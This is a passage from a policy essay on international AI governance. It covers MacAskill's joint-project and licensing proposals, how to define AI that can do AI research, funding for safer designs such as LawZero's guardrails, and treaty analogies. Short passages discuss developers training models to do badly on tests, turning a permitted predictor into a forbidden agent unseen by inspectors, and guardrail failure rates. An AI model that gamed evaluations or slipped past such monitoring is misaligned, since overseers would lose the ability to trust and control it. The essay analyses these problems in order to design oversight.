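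MacAskill also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, but his proposed distribution of votes only partly achieves this. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% together, and all countries in good standing 10%. New members could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes, and the other members could not reach even a simple majority without the United States. MacAskill's summary adds that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree, but his draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the United States and new members holding the full 23% could outvote all the other founders, even on major decisions.

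Physical controls are meant to make up for this. The founders would hold parts of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use the weights without combining enough of the parts. That protects a stored model, but a model in use normally has to be decrypted inside the data centre. Sealed areas of AI chips might protect it there, but Brundage wrote that frontier models were too large for them. The founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill suspects that the US government would refuse this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

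The United States might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other founding members could also threaten to withhold essential equipment. MacAskill thinks a project is most likely if American leaders come to expect AI to improve itself explosively, but he thinks they will more likely compare it to electricity or the internet.

China could buy a share but could not block a decision without many allies. Countries that trained very large models without permission would lose their share of the profits and all AI-related trade with the members. These penalties might persuade a country with no frontier developers to join. China has several and already faces export controls on chips, so it would have less to lose. If China stayed out, its developers would be outside the project, just as they would be outside Belfield's agency of American allies.

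MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that self-improving software would cause a fairly modest acceleration, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. He also worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. These doubts all make well-regulated private development look better by comparison.

### A monopoly on only the most dangerous training

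Most proposals for an exclusive project would give it all frontier development, including systems that could help society cope with AI. In a companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests a narrower monopoly. It would cover a training run only if the run exceeds a compute threshold and aims to produce AI that can do one of two things:

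- meaningfully automate machine-learning research, machine-learning engineering or chip design
- produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

He worries most about the ability to automate AI research because it could make all the others arrive very quickly. People would have little time to move from systems they can control to ones they may be unable to control. A small lead could also become a decisive advantage over rivals.

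Governments would meanwhile fund AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiation and rapid education, or build it in the joint project. MacAskill calls these abilities "artificial wisdom". They could help officials keep up with events and find mutually beneficial agreements. A country would also gain from its rivals having some of these abilities, such as being better at finding treaties that benefit both sides. Companies could keep doing profitable work, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they shared in the benefits.

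MacAskill offers two ways to apply the rule. Under licensing, a company needs permission for every training run above the threshold. The project grants permission if it trusts the company and the company accepts oversight and agrees not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Under simple prohibition, companies don't need permission, but training a prohibited system above the threshold is a crime. He calls licensing more restrictive and simple prohibition riskier. His draft treaty uses licensing, with a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP that the project can change. That is about seven times the computation that the new European laboratory might get in a year.

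He thinks either version is enforceable because only a handful of companies could afford such runs. The project could test models at intervals during training and place its own supervisors inside the companies. A company that cheated would risk exposure by its staff, a ban on further training and prison for those responsible, while an honest company could still earn large profits. He argues that the law wouldn't need an exact list of prohibited abilities, just as it doesn't need to define every possible form of fraud.

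MacAskill concedes that the rule might miss some dangerous abilities, and that someone might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one. The second risk is serious because adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. If one company trained a permitted model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, another could teach it AI research with less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or one-fiftieth of the threshold. The rule would therefore have to count the original training as well as the adaptation, and permitted weights would need nearly as much protection as prohibited ones. MacAskill accepts that these problems may prove too difficult, but thinks the benefits of helpful AI could justify slightly more risk.

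### Defining AI that can do AI research

MacAskill's note doesn't define AI that can do AI research, and one reader asked how anyone would draw a clear line around it. Amodei reports that models now write most of the code at frontier companies, which makes the line harder to draw. There are at least three ways to try.

A rule could restrict training based on its purpose. Inspectors would check whether a developer rewarded a model for designing AI experiments or speeding up training code. This would catch a system that a company openly built for research. But training a model on ordinary software also teaches it much of what a machine-learning engineer does, so a company could get a similar result without training on any prohibited task.

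A rule could instead set tests, such as reproducing a research result or making a small model train faster. Current models can already do some of this work, so the tests would have to detect a meaningful improvement over them. Almost any model that is better at programming might then fail. The results also depend on how many steps the model may take and which tools it has. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the chosen tests.

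The remaining option is to measure the effect on research inside the company. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research can then speed up by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

Raising the share of work done by AI from 50% to 60% raises this limit from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 90% to 95% raises the limit from 10 to 20. Knowing only that AI does most of the work therefore tells us little about how close a company is to an explosive acceleration, which depends on the tasks that still need people. Embedded evaluators could study those tasks directly. But they would be measuring how a company uses a finished model, which is too late to decide whether the company may train it.

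These difficulties weaken the comparison with fraud. A company could break MacAskill's rule by making a better programming assistant, whereas an accountant doesn't commit fraud by getting better at accounting. Programming is also one of the main commercial uses of AI, so companies would have more to gain from testing the limits than he suggests. A vague definition causes fewer problems under licensing, because a company learns whether a project is allowed before spending money on it. Under a simple prohibition, it would have to guess, with prison as a possible penalty.

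The helpful systems would raise the same question. A program that forecasts AI progress needs to understand AI research, and one that analyses policy well needs broad knowledge. Bengio's Scientist AI would be well suited to forecasting, but he also wants it to help with research on smarter AI, so a large version might belong on both of MacAskill's lists. A workable rule would probably combine limits on training tasks, a changing set of tests, and examiners who can decide doubtful cases. It could reliably stop companies from openly building an automated researcher, but it could not reliably stop general models from gradually gaining the same ability.

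### Red lines first, or a laboratory first

Some advocates of regulation see a CERN for AI as a distraction. They believe the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, and that catastrophic risks may be close. They argue that a research centre with no power over companies would not change those companies' incentives, and that a new public laboratory would spend years catching up. They think merging the frontier companies during a pause would help, but that the companies' leaders are unlikely to agree. They want governments to agree first on red lines, meaning things no developer may do, and then create an inspection agency to enforce them.

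This order has worked before. Countries agreed on a general treaty to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added binding limits two years later. The nuclear example is less helpful, because the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The criticism is also stronger against some projects than others. European research money would not otherwise pay for inspections in Texas or Shenzhen, but a treaty for an exclusive project would need the same diplomats and political support as a treaty on red lines.

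An inspection agency and a joint laboratory can make each other's work easier. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes an agency that would control access to chips, much as in Belfield's plan. One international facility would carry out the frontier training runs and share its models under the agency's supervision. Inspectors would then have a single main site to watch, and countries that gave up their own frontier training would get something in return. Enforcement also depends on research, because enforcing a red line requires good tests for whether a model has crossed it.

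That reply supports a modest research centre now to develop tests and safer designs, and perhaps a shared facility once governments have agreed to limits. It gives much less support to a public competitor that joins the race before limits exist. MacAskill's narrow rule could also begin without a joint laboratory, because an inspection agency could issue the licences and examine the companies' training runs. Governments would need the laboratory only if they wanted the prohibited research done under their control.

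## Paying for alternative designs, and whether they can compete

A public laboratory with its own computers would still have to decide which kind of AI to build, and the easiest choice is the kind everyone else builds. Money, engineers and equipment are already concentrated on large models trained by imitation and reward. An alternative design has to be good enough to overcome that head start, unless someone pays to reduce it.

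### Why a good idea can stay behind

Investors mostly fund methods that already work, and each success makes the same method easier to use next time. Students learn it, engineers write software for it and customers get used to its products. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, see an opportunity in this, because what people build later depends on the foundations available. But they warn that which approach wins may be partly inevitable, and that challenging one backed by rich companies could be very expensive. They think it is more realistic to give promising early approaches a serious trial than to keep supporting ones that should have taken off already.

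Equipment adds to the head start. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. Unsuitable hardware once held neural networks back. Researchers knew the main training method by the 1980s, but it needs huge numbers of simultaneous multiplications, which ordinary processors did too slowly. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, did these well. Hooker mentions a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 processor cores. A year later, researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

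Today's AI chips suit the leading method even more closely. Suppose standard training uses 40% of a chip's theoretical speed, while a new design with many steps that must run one after another uses 5%. The new design then gets one-eighth as much computation from the same chips. This problem is smaller for some alternatives. Scientist AI's predictor is a neural network and can use the same chips, although considering many sets of hypotheses for each question would make its answers more expensive.

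Safety also brings a developer less income than it is worth to society. A company that prevents an incident like the Hugging Face break-in protects other organisations, which don't pay it for that protection. If it spends heavily to prove that a safer design works, its competitors can copy the idea.

Private investors sometimes back departures from the leading method. David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion this year for his company Ineffable Intelligence, according to Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026). But Silver is best known for reinforcement learning, so this money probably won't support designs that avoid training by reward.

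### Replacing agents or supervising them

A developer may give up capability, money or time by choosing a safer design. How much depends heavily on whether the design is meant to replace today's agents or to supervise them.

A replacement for AI agents has to do most of the work customers now give them, at a similar price. If it writes worse software or needs a person to carry out every step, many customers will keep using agents. A replacement therefore needs roughly frontier-level capability, and probably very large training runs.

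A supervisor leaves the agent in place and blocks its dangerous actions. It has to recognise a harmful change to a program, which is a narrower task than writing the program. The task is still hard, since Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The developer keeps the agent's abilities but has to run extra computation and accept delays and false alarms.

False alarms could be the largest of these costs. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a guardrail blocks 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each blocked action, the reviews take almost 340 hours. To cut false alarms to about one per harmful action caught, the guardrail would have to block only 0.01% of harmless actions. A funder who wants companies to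 adopt a guardrail should therefore pay for work on reducing false alarms as well as improving detection.

### What each kind of funding can correct

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Early research has nothing to sell, and others can copy it | The funder chooses the design and pays even if it fails |
| Access to computing power | Newcomers can't afford large experiments | The chips may suit the leading method best |
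| Prizes | The funder doesn't know who has the best idea | Entrants need money before they win |
| Advance market commitments | A finished product may have too few buyers | The funder must define success in advance |
| Public procurement | Buyers don't reward safety | Governments are only part of the market |
| Safety rules | Careful developers lose to careless ones | Regulators need good tests and the power to enforce them |

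Grants suit designs that are still mostly theoretical, and funders can combine them with other support. Britain's Alignment Project, which Canada joined in July 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025), offers research grants, computing access and venture capital for work on alignment.

Programmes that provide computing power differ in what they let people build. In May, the Government of Canada (2026) announced C$66 million for 44 projects by smaller companies, an average of C$1.5 million each. Google's offer to up to 200 European scientists includes $3 million in computing credits, or about $15,000 each if all places are filled, and direct access to its frontier models. The offer may speed up their research, but $15,000 is too little to train a rival design, and the scientists may come to depend more on the existing one.

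Prizes work best when anyone can recognise success. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross a desert course of roughly 140 miles, and no entrant got further than about seven. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's team won $2 million. Success is harder to define for safe AI. A prize for catching harmful actions in a hidden set of tests could improve guardrails, but the winning guardrail might still miss a kind of attack the judges hadn't imagined.

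Governments can also support safer designs through their ordinary purchasing. A ministry could refuse to connect an agent to its computers without an independent guardrail, which would give guardrail developers a customer. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) suggests that Canada's interest in safety-first AI may influence its procurement standards and public funding criteria.

A safety rule extends the demand for safer designs to private buyers. A 1970 American law required deep cuts in car emissions that manufacturers didn't yet know how to make. The deadlines slipped, but most new cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. The law created a market for a device that cleaned the existing engine's exhaust, much as a guardrail would supervise an existing agent. At September's ALL IN conference in Montreal, Aidan Gomez of Cohere proposed requiring developers to prove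 their technology safe before deploying it, Mondaq reports. Such a rule would favour any design that makes the proof easier, without requiring a particular one. It would also be hard on small developers if the proof were expensive.

### A promise to buy

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that doesn't yet exist, if it meets a stated standard. The best-known one was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to the scheme, which began in 2009. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the fund paid them another $3.50 a dose for roughly the first fifth.

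In a 2020 review, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder credited the scheme with three vaccines and more than 150 million immunised children, and estimated that it had saved 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of these children would have received a vaccine anyway. The economists made a rough comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, and found that coverage of pneumococcal vaccine in the poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner.

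However, the first two vaccines were already in late development for richer markets. So the scheme is good evidence that a promised market can get a nearly finished product made in large quantities, and weaker evidence that it can produce new science.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose a safer design costs $1 billion to develop, has a 60% chance of working, and would then earn $0.8 billion from private sales. The developer's expected result is

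0.6 × 0.8 − 1 = −$0.52 billion,

so a company that cares only about profit won't try. If governments promise a further $1.2 billion for a working system, the expected result becomes

0.6 × (0.8 + 1.2) − 1 = $0.2 billion.

The governments pay nothing if the design fails, so their expected cost is $0.72 billion. A grant of just over $0.52 billion would also make the project worthwhile, but the governments would lose that money if the design failed.

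The promise has to be larger if the developer is less confident or has to wait for the income. At a 40% chance of success, the same promise leaves an expected loss of $0.2 billion. At 60%, if the developer's capital costs 10% a year, a delay of about two years between spending and income erases the expected gain. A nonprofit that can't raise the first billion couldn't respond at all.

A bigger promise can also pay for more than one attempt. Suppose two developers try different designs, each with an independent 60% chance of success, and split the income equally if both succeed. Each then expects $0.84 billion in income, less than its costs, so the second developer would stay out. Raising the promise to about $1.6 billion would let both break even and increase the chance that at least one design works from 60% to 84%.

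For AI, the standard would be the hardest part to write. A vaccine buyer can specify which strains a vaccine must cover, but no test yet shows that a general AI system is safe. If the standard were a fixed set of tests, developers could train systems to pass them without making the systems safer in use. A commitment would suit a guardrail better than a complete replacement for agents, because the buyer can measure a guardrail's detection, false alarms and delay, and pay part of the money only after a period of real use. Scientist AI isn't ready for a commitment, because it first needs grants and computing power to show that a working version is possible.

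### Canada and Germany's commitment to LawZero

On 16 September 2026, at the conference where Gomez spoke, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero. Canada's share is up to C$150 million and Germany's is up to €100 million. Germany's share is worth more than C$160 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, so the two shares add up to slightly more than the announced total.

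The decision took some time. Germany and Canada had signed a declaration on AI cooperation in February (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said his government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026).

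LawZero (2026) says the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which it will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. It hasn't said how many chips it will have. LawZero expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for today's frontier models while LawZero works towards its own safe advanced AI, so the money will help supervise current models and, eventually, replace them.

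Neither government has publicly reported a payment since the announcement. EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* reports that Germany's share depends on a notification involving the European Commission, presumably under EU state aid rules. When Solomon visited Berlin in early November, his department announced no new funding terms or deadlines.

At about 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, C$300 million is roughly US$215 million, six times the just over US$35 million that LawZero had raised in total by August 2025 (LawZero, 2025). The investment will make LawZero depend heavily on two governments, although BetaKit reports that it chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure. Solomon and his German counterpart both presented the investment as a way to strengthen their countries' technological independence, a goal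 that could conflict with sharing a safer design widely.

The commitment is tiny compared with the industry's spending. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, they would spend US$215 million in about two and a half hours. The comparison exaggerates LawZero's disadvantage, because much of that spending is for data centres that serve customers. But LawZero's money also has to cover salaries and several years of work.

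If LawZero spent US$100 million renting chips at $2 an hour each, it would get roughly 50 million chip-hours. With each chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the training computation of GPT-4. This should be enough to test the design seriously and perhaps to train a useful guardrail. It is probably not enough to replace the best agents of 2026, especially since failed attempts at a new method will use some of the computation.

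### When funding a safer design could backfire

Money for a safer design can also speed up the dangerous kind of AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider this risk very small for applications far from core AI research, such as negotiation tools. Such applications might attract investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from more dangerous work. New ways of building AI could have a larger effect. For instance, a method that made Scientist AI's predictions more accurate might also help an ordinary agent plan.

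LawZero's small budget is only partly reassuring, because important ideas can be cheap to develop. The inventors of the transformer trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would compare the benefit of having a technology sooner with the preparation that society loses if AI as a whole arrives earlier. As an invented example, suppose each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and a new design has a 10% chance of removing 2 points. The design would then reduce the chance by an average of 0.2 points, so funding it makes sense unless it is expected to bring dangerous AI forward by more than two months. US$215 million seems unlikely to speed up an industry of this size that much unless it produces a breakthrough that others copy.

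Funders can reduce the risk by paying first for guardrails, tests and better-labelled data, and by requiring a review before LawZero publishes methods that would make any model more capable. But withholding too much detail would prevent outside researchers from checking whether the design is safe.

Governments may also choose the wrong design. Nobody has yet published results from a trained Scientist AI, and LawZero's announcement mentions no technical milestones that the funding depends on. It would be better to pay in stages, starting with the cheap test on an existing language model, and to make each later payment depend on the results. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows that a public funder can change its plans when its assumptions no longer hold. Funding several designs would be safer still, but dividing C$300 million among many might leave each without enough computing power for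 a fair test.

The money could also arrive too late. Seven months passed between Canada's letter of intent and the joint announcement, and LawZero still has to set up its computers and hire staff. Even a mutual pause might end before LawZero finished. Agents may change so much that a guardrail for today's systems no longer works, or companies may build a similar one themselves, in which case the grant mostly replaces private spending. If AI automates research, a later team might repeat several years of LawZero's work for very little money.

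Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept these possibilities but argue that even a short-lived lead can be valuable if it comes at a crucial time. They recommend work that would still be useful if AI methods changed, such as building high-quality datasets, and work that markets neglect or that AI will be slow to automate because the work needs human input. Sorting text into facts and claims for Scientist AI could produce such a dataset. A guardrail is more likely than a replacement to be ready in time, because it can work with the agents companies already have.

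## Whether a safer substitute makes agreement easier

A safer design could be useful even before it won many customers, because governments might be more willing to restrict general-purpose agents if another kind of AI did much of the same work. In support of this idea, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

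If the same is true of AI, neither proposal may be able to go first. An agreement is supposed to give researchers time to build a safer design, but governments may not agree until that design exists. Past treaties on biological weapons, missile defence and the ozone layer support different conclusions about whether the agreement or the safer substitute has to come first.

### Biological weapons and missile defence

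The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had had nuclear weapons for more than twenty years. Emery‑Xu and colleagues quote a British assessment that biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". Having nuclear weapons as a substitute probably made the treaty easier to accept. But biological weapons could also harm the side that used them, and a ban kept a cheap weapon of mass destruction away from poorer countries. Because these were also reasons to accept a ban, it is hard to tell how much the substitute contributed.

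The substitute didn't guarantee compliance either. The Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal but still ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention. Governments signed it without verification provisions because they didn't think a violation would critically threaten their security. They would probably worry much more about a secret superintelligence project.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also from 1972, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a few sites for shooting down incoming missiles. Emery‑Xu and colleagues include it among their cases but don't name a substitute for missile defences. The closest candidate is the threat of retaliation, which both countries already relied on for protection. A simpler explanation for the agreement is that missile defences didn't work well enough to change the strategic balance. The United States withdrew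 in 2002, after the technology had begun to look practical. A limit on AI agents could fail in the same way if governments accept it while agents are unreliable and abandon it once the agents improve.

The claim about substitutes is also hard to disprove, because someone has to judge whether a technology was powerful and whether its substitute was ready. Almost every weapon has another that can do part of its job. Emery‑Xu and colleagues include the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention in their list of arms-control treaties. Both fit the claim, since the superpowers kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft and had other weapons that could replace poison gas. But major powers accepted inspections under both treaties, which weakens the paper's separate claim that such countries have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring.

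### The ozone treaty came before the products

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans by 1978, which was easy because pump sprays were a cheap replacement. Refrigeration and air conditioning, however, needed replacement chemicals. Chemists had known the likely candidates for decades but still had to study their toxicity and find ways to make them cheaply at scale.

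In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2021) explains that some manufacturers began this research in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new regulation. The 1987 Montreal Protocol changed that by requiring a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and restricting trade with countries that didn't join.

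To measure the treaty's effect, Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. The comparison group was air pollutants with similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Relative to this group, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% after the treaty and articles by about 500%. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals, gives increases of 135% and 180%. The effect is large by both methods, but its exact size is uncertain.

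Patent data suggest that substitutes were not readily available during the negotiations, contrary to some accounts. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents would have jumped as soon as the treaty created a market for them. Instead, the number rose gradually, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. The peer-reviewed version of the study, Dugoua (2025), also rejects those accounts.

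Economic models predict that countries sign environmental agreements only when compliance is cheap. Dugoua argues that it may be enough for them to *expect* compliance to become cheap. A list of candidate substitutes existed before governments agreed to a modest but binding treaty, whose first target reflected what the industry thought it could achieve with enough research. That research lowered the cost of going further, and once there were working products, governments agreed on a complete ban in amendments of 1990 and 1992.

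This is encouraging for AI because the alternative designs are at about the stage CFC substitutes had reached in 1987. Researchers can describe them but haven't shown that they work at full scale. Dugoua also knows of no research grants or subsidies for CFC substitutes, so the treaty seems to have created demand for them largely by itself.

But CFCs gave no country a military advantage, so the ozone treaty does not contradict the claim about military technology. It is a better guide to the commercial side of AI. Some CFC substitutes still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did, and others were powerful greenhouse gases. Governments later agreed to restrict both kinds. An AI agreement that approved particular designs would likewise need a way to withdraw approval.

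### What the alternatives could replace

The main alternative designs would replace different parts of what general agents do.

| Design | Benefits it could supply | Benefits it would not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, such as Scientist AI | Forecasts, diagnoses, scientific hypotheses, warnings about risky actions | Long tasks completed without a person, such as writing and testing a large program |
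| Verified controller | Control of power grids and other systems that engineers can model well | Work that depends on how people will react |
| Narrow services | Translation, molecule design, image recognition | Coordination of many different tasks, unless people do it |

Together these could provide much of what hospitals, laboratories and power companies want from AI, but they would be a poor replacement for agents that work on software for days without supervision. Companies that sell or use such agents would still lose something under an agreement, though less than if they had no alternative.

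An agreement restricting general agents would also leave armed forces with many uses of AI. A predictor could help intelligence analysts, and a narrow system could guide a drone. But armed forces would lose agents that can break into many computer systems at once, plan a whole operation or speed up AI research. A safer design can't fully replace these uses, because they depend on the combination of autonomy and broad ability that the agreement would restrict. Verified software could make hacking agents less valuable by leaving them fewer flaws to exploit.

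An invented addition to Gan's payoff table shows how much this matters. In the original table, a mutual pause can hold if each country has at least a 32% chance of discovering the other's breakout in time. Suppose agents also bring commercial benefits worth 0.5 to any country that races, and ignore the chance that a catastrophe destroys them. A breakout is then worth 3.7 if it succeeds and 1.5 if the other country responds, while a mutual pause is still worth 2.5. The necessary chance of discovery rises to

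(3.7 − 2.5) ÷ (3.7 − 1.5) ≈ 55%.

The requirement falls to 36% if a safer design gives both countries four-fifths of the commercial benefits during the pause, and returns to 32% if it gives them all the benefits. It goes no lower, because the country that breaks out could still win strategic control. A commercial substitute can therefore make an agreement considerably easier to keep, but the countries still need monitoring to counter the military temptation to break it.

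Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe a more hopeful possibility, in which developers learn to align one class of advanced systems with their intentions. If other systems were only modestly more capable, countries would have little reason to build them, and preventing the technology from spreading to more countries might be enough. Similarly, once the nuclear superpowers could each survive an attack and retaliate, an extra warhead added little, which made it easier to agree on reductions. Nobody knows whether the advantage of more dangerous AI will level off in this way, and it may keep growing if agents can automate AI research.

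### Telling a predictor from an agent

An agreement that permits safer designs is more attractive than a general ban but harder to check. Under a ban on all training above a certain size, inspectors only have to find a large run to prove a violation. If the agreement allows large predictors, inspectors also have to find out what the run is producing. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that rules that draw fine distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable activities make inspectors more likely to discover a breach too late.

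American officials and scientists faced this problem with nuclear energy in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, their plan for international control of atomic energy, argued that disputes over which nuclear work was acceptable would doom an agreement based on inspections. It proposed giving the dangerous work to an international body instead. Governments never adopted the plan, and countries with civilian nuclear programmes have argued with inspectors ever since about what those programmes are for.

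Some designs are easier to check than others. A narrow service may need too little computation to reach the threshold, and inspectors can confirm that its training data covers only one subject, such as proteins. A verified controller comes with a certificate for a particular task, although someone still has to check that the software in use is the certified version.

A large predictor is the hardest case because it learns about almost everything and can use the same chips as an agent. Inspectors could examine the training code for forbidden rewards, such as rewards for completing tasks. But after training, the owner can turn the predictor into an agent by running it in a loop. This doesn't change the permitted predictor's parameters, so an inspector who examined only the model would find nothing wrong.

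The owner could also retrain the predictor to make it a better agent. If the original training took 289 days, as in the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, retraining with 1% of the computation would take about three days on the same chips. A country with a lawful predictor would then be days away from a forbidden agent, rather than most of a year. Permitting the substitute can therefore shorten the response window that makes an agreement possible.

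Inspectors could instead watch how people use the predictor. But a guardrail built on Scientist AI would receive a constant stream of automated questions about an agent's proposed actions, and a predictor used to control an agent would receive similar ones. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors would have to know whether the software used the answers to block actions or to choose them. That might mean reading confidential questions from companies and armed forces.

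The most practical rule would probably cover both the predictor and the systems around it. The weights would stay in monitored data centres, only approved software could query them, and customers elsewhere would receive only the answers. A cautious agreement would require similar supervision for agents, so a predictor wouldn't save inspectors much work, though it might make governments more willing to accept an agreement.

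### Research that rivals could share

The United States and China would both have to trust any method for telling permitted designs from forbidden ones, which is a reason to develop it together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine when such joint work is too risky. Their co-authors include Bengio and Trager. They consider four dangers:

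- The research makes the most capable AI systems in the world more capable still.
- It helps a rival catch up or get ahead.
- It reveals other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It gives a participant an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research by these criteria and favour two, verification mechanisms and shared protocols. Research on how to confirm the amount of computation in a training run, for instance, probably won't make a model more capable. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, such as a common definition of an AI incident. But a country could hide a flaw in a verification tool, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying people who find flaws. Protocols carry less technical risk, but governments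 may try to write standards that favour their own companies.

Bucknall and colleagues find the other two areas, shared infrastructure and methods for evaluating models, more difficult. Researchers could use a shared computing cluster to build dangerous systems as well as to study safety. The methods evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability can also improve products. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" is useful in tests and also raises performance on many ordinary tasks. They don't rule out cooperation in these areas. For example, tests for false or biased answers are less sensitive than tests of hacking ability.

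Bucknall and colleagues don't assess alternative designs separately, but their concern about passing on capability applies strongly to such designs, because better prediction methods could also improve agents. A guardrail against hacking would need to recognise attacks that governments prefer to keep secret. Proof-checking software looks safer to share, although Bucknall and colleagues caution that formal verification can reveal properties of a system that its developers didn't know about. The best subject for joint work may be the checking problem itself, including agreed definitions of permitted designs and tests for software that turns a predictor into an agent.

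Countries have shared limited technical knowledge with rivals before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for electronic locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The two countries later jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions, which helped arms-control talks. Cooperation on AI safety would also build on existing contacts, because American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country since 2017. However, most American papers in the field still have no foreign co-author. The assessments by Bucknall and colleagues also compare only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits.

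### When a promised design delays restraint

A promising design could also make an agreement less likely. If officials expect safe AI within two years, they may see no reason to accept burdensome limits now. Companies could use the same expectation to argue against regulation, or point to a new guardrail as proof that larger agents are safe enough.

Something like this happened with missile defence. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down largely because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on Reagan's planned missile shield to laboratories, and Reagan refused. The hope of protection helped to block an agreement, but the United States never built the shield as planned. The two leaders still signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles the following year, after Gorbachev stopped making it depend on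 limits to the shield.

In the ozone case, manufacturers stopped work on CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded. Similarly, if the hope of a safer AI design weakened support for limits, fewer customers would need the design, and private investors might lose interest in it. Public grants such as LawZero's could keep the research going, but they wouldn't create a market.

A safer design may also strengthen support for restraint, since people are more likely to accept a limit if they can see a replacement for what they are giving up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI. Much probably depends on what governments promise. If they say that limits will follow once a safe design is ready, delays in the research will delay the limits. They could instead set modest limits with fixed dates, as the ozone treaty did, and let independent examiners exempt a design after it passes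 agreed tests. Developers would then have a reason to finish the safer design, and the limits would still apply if they failed.
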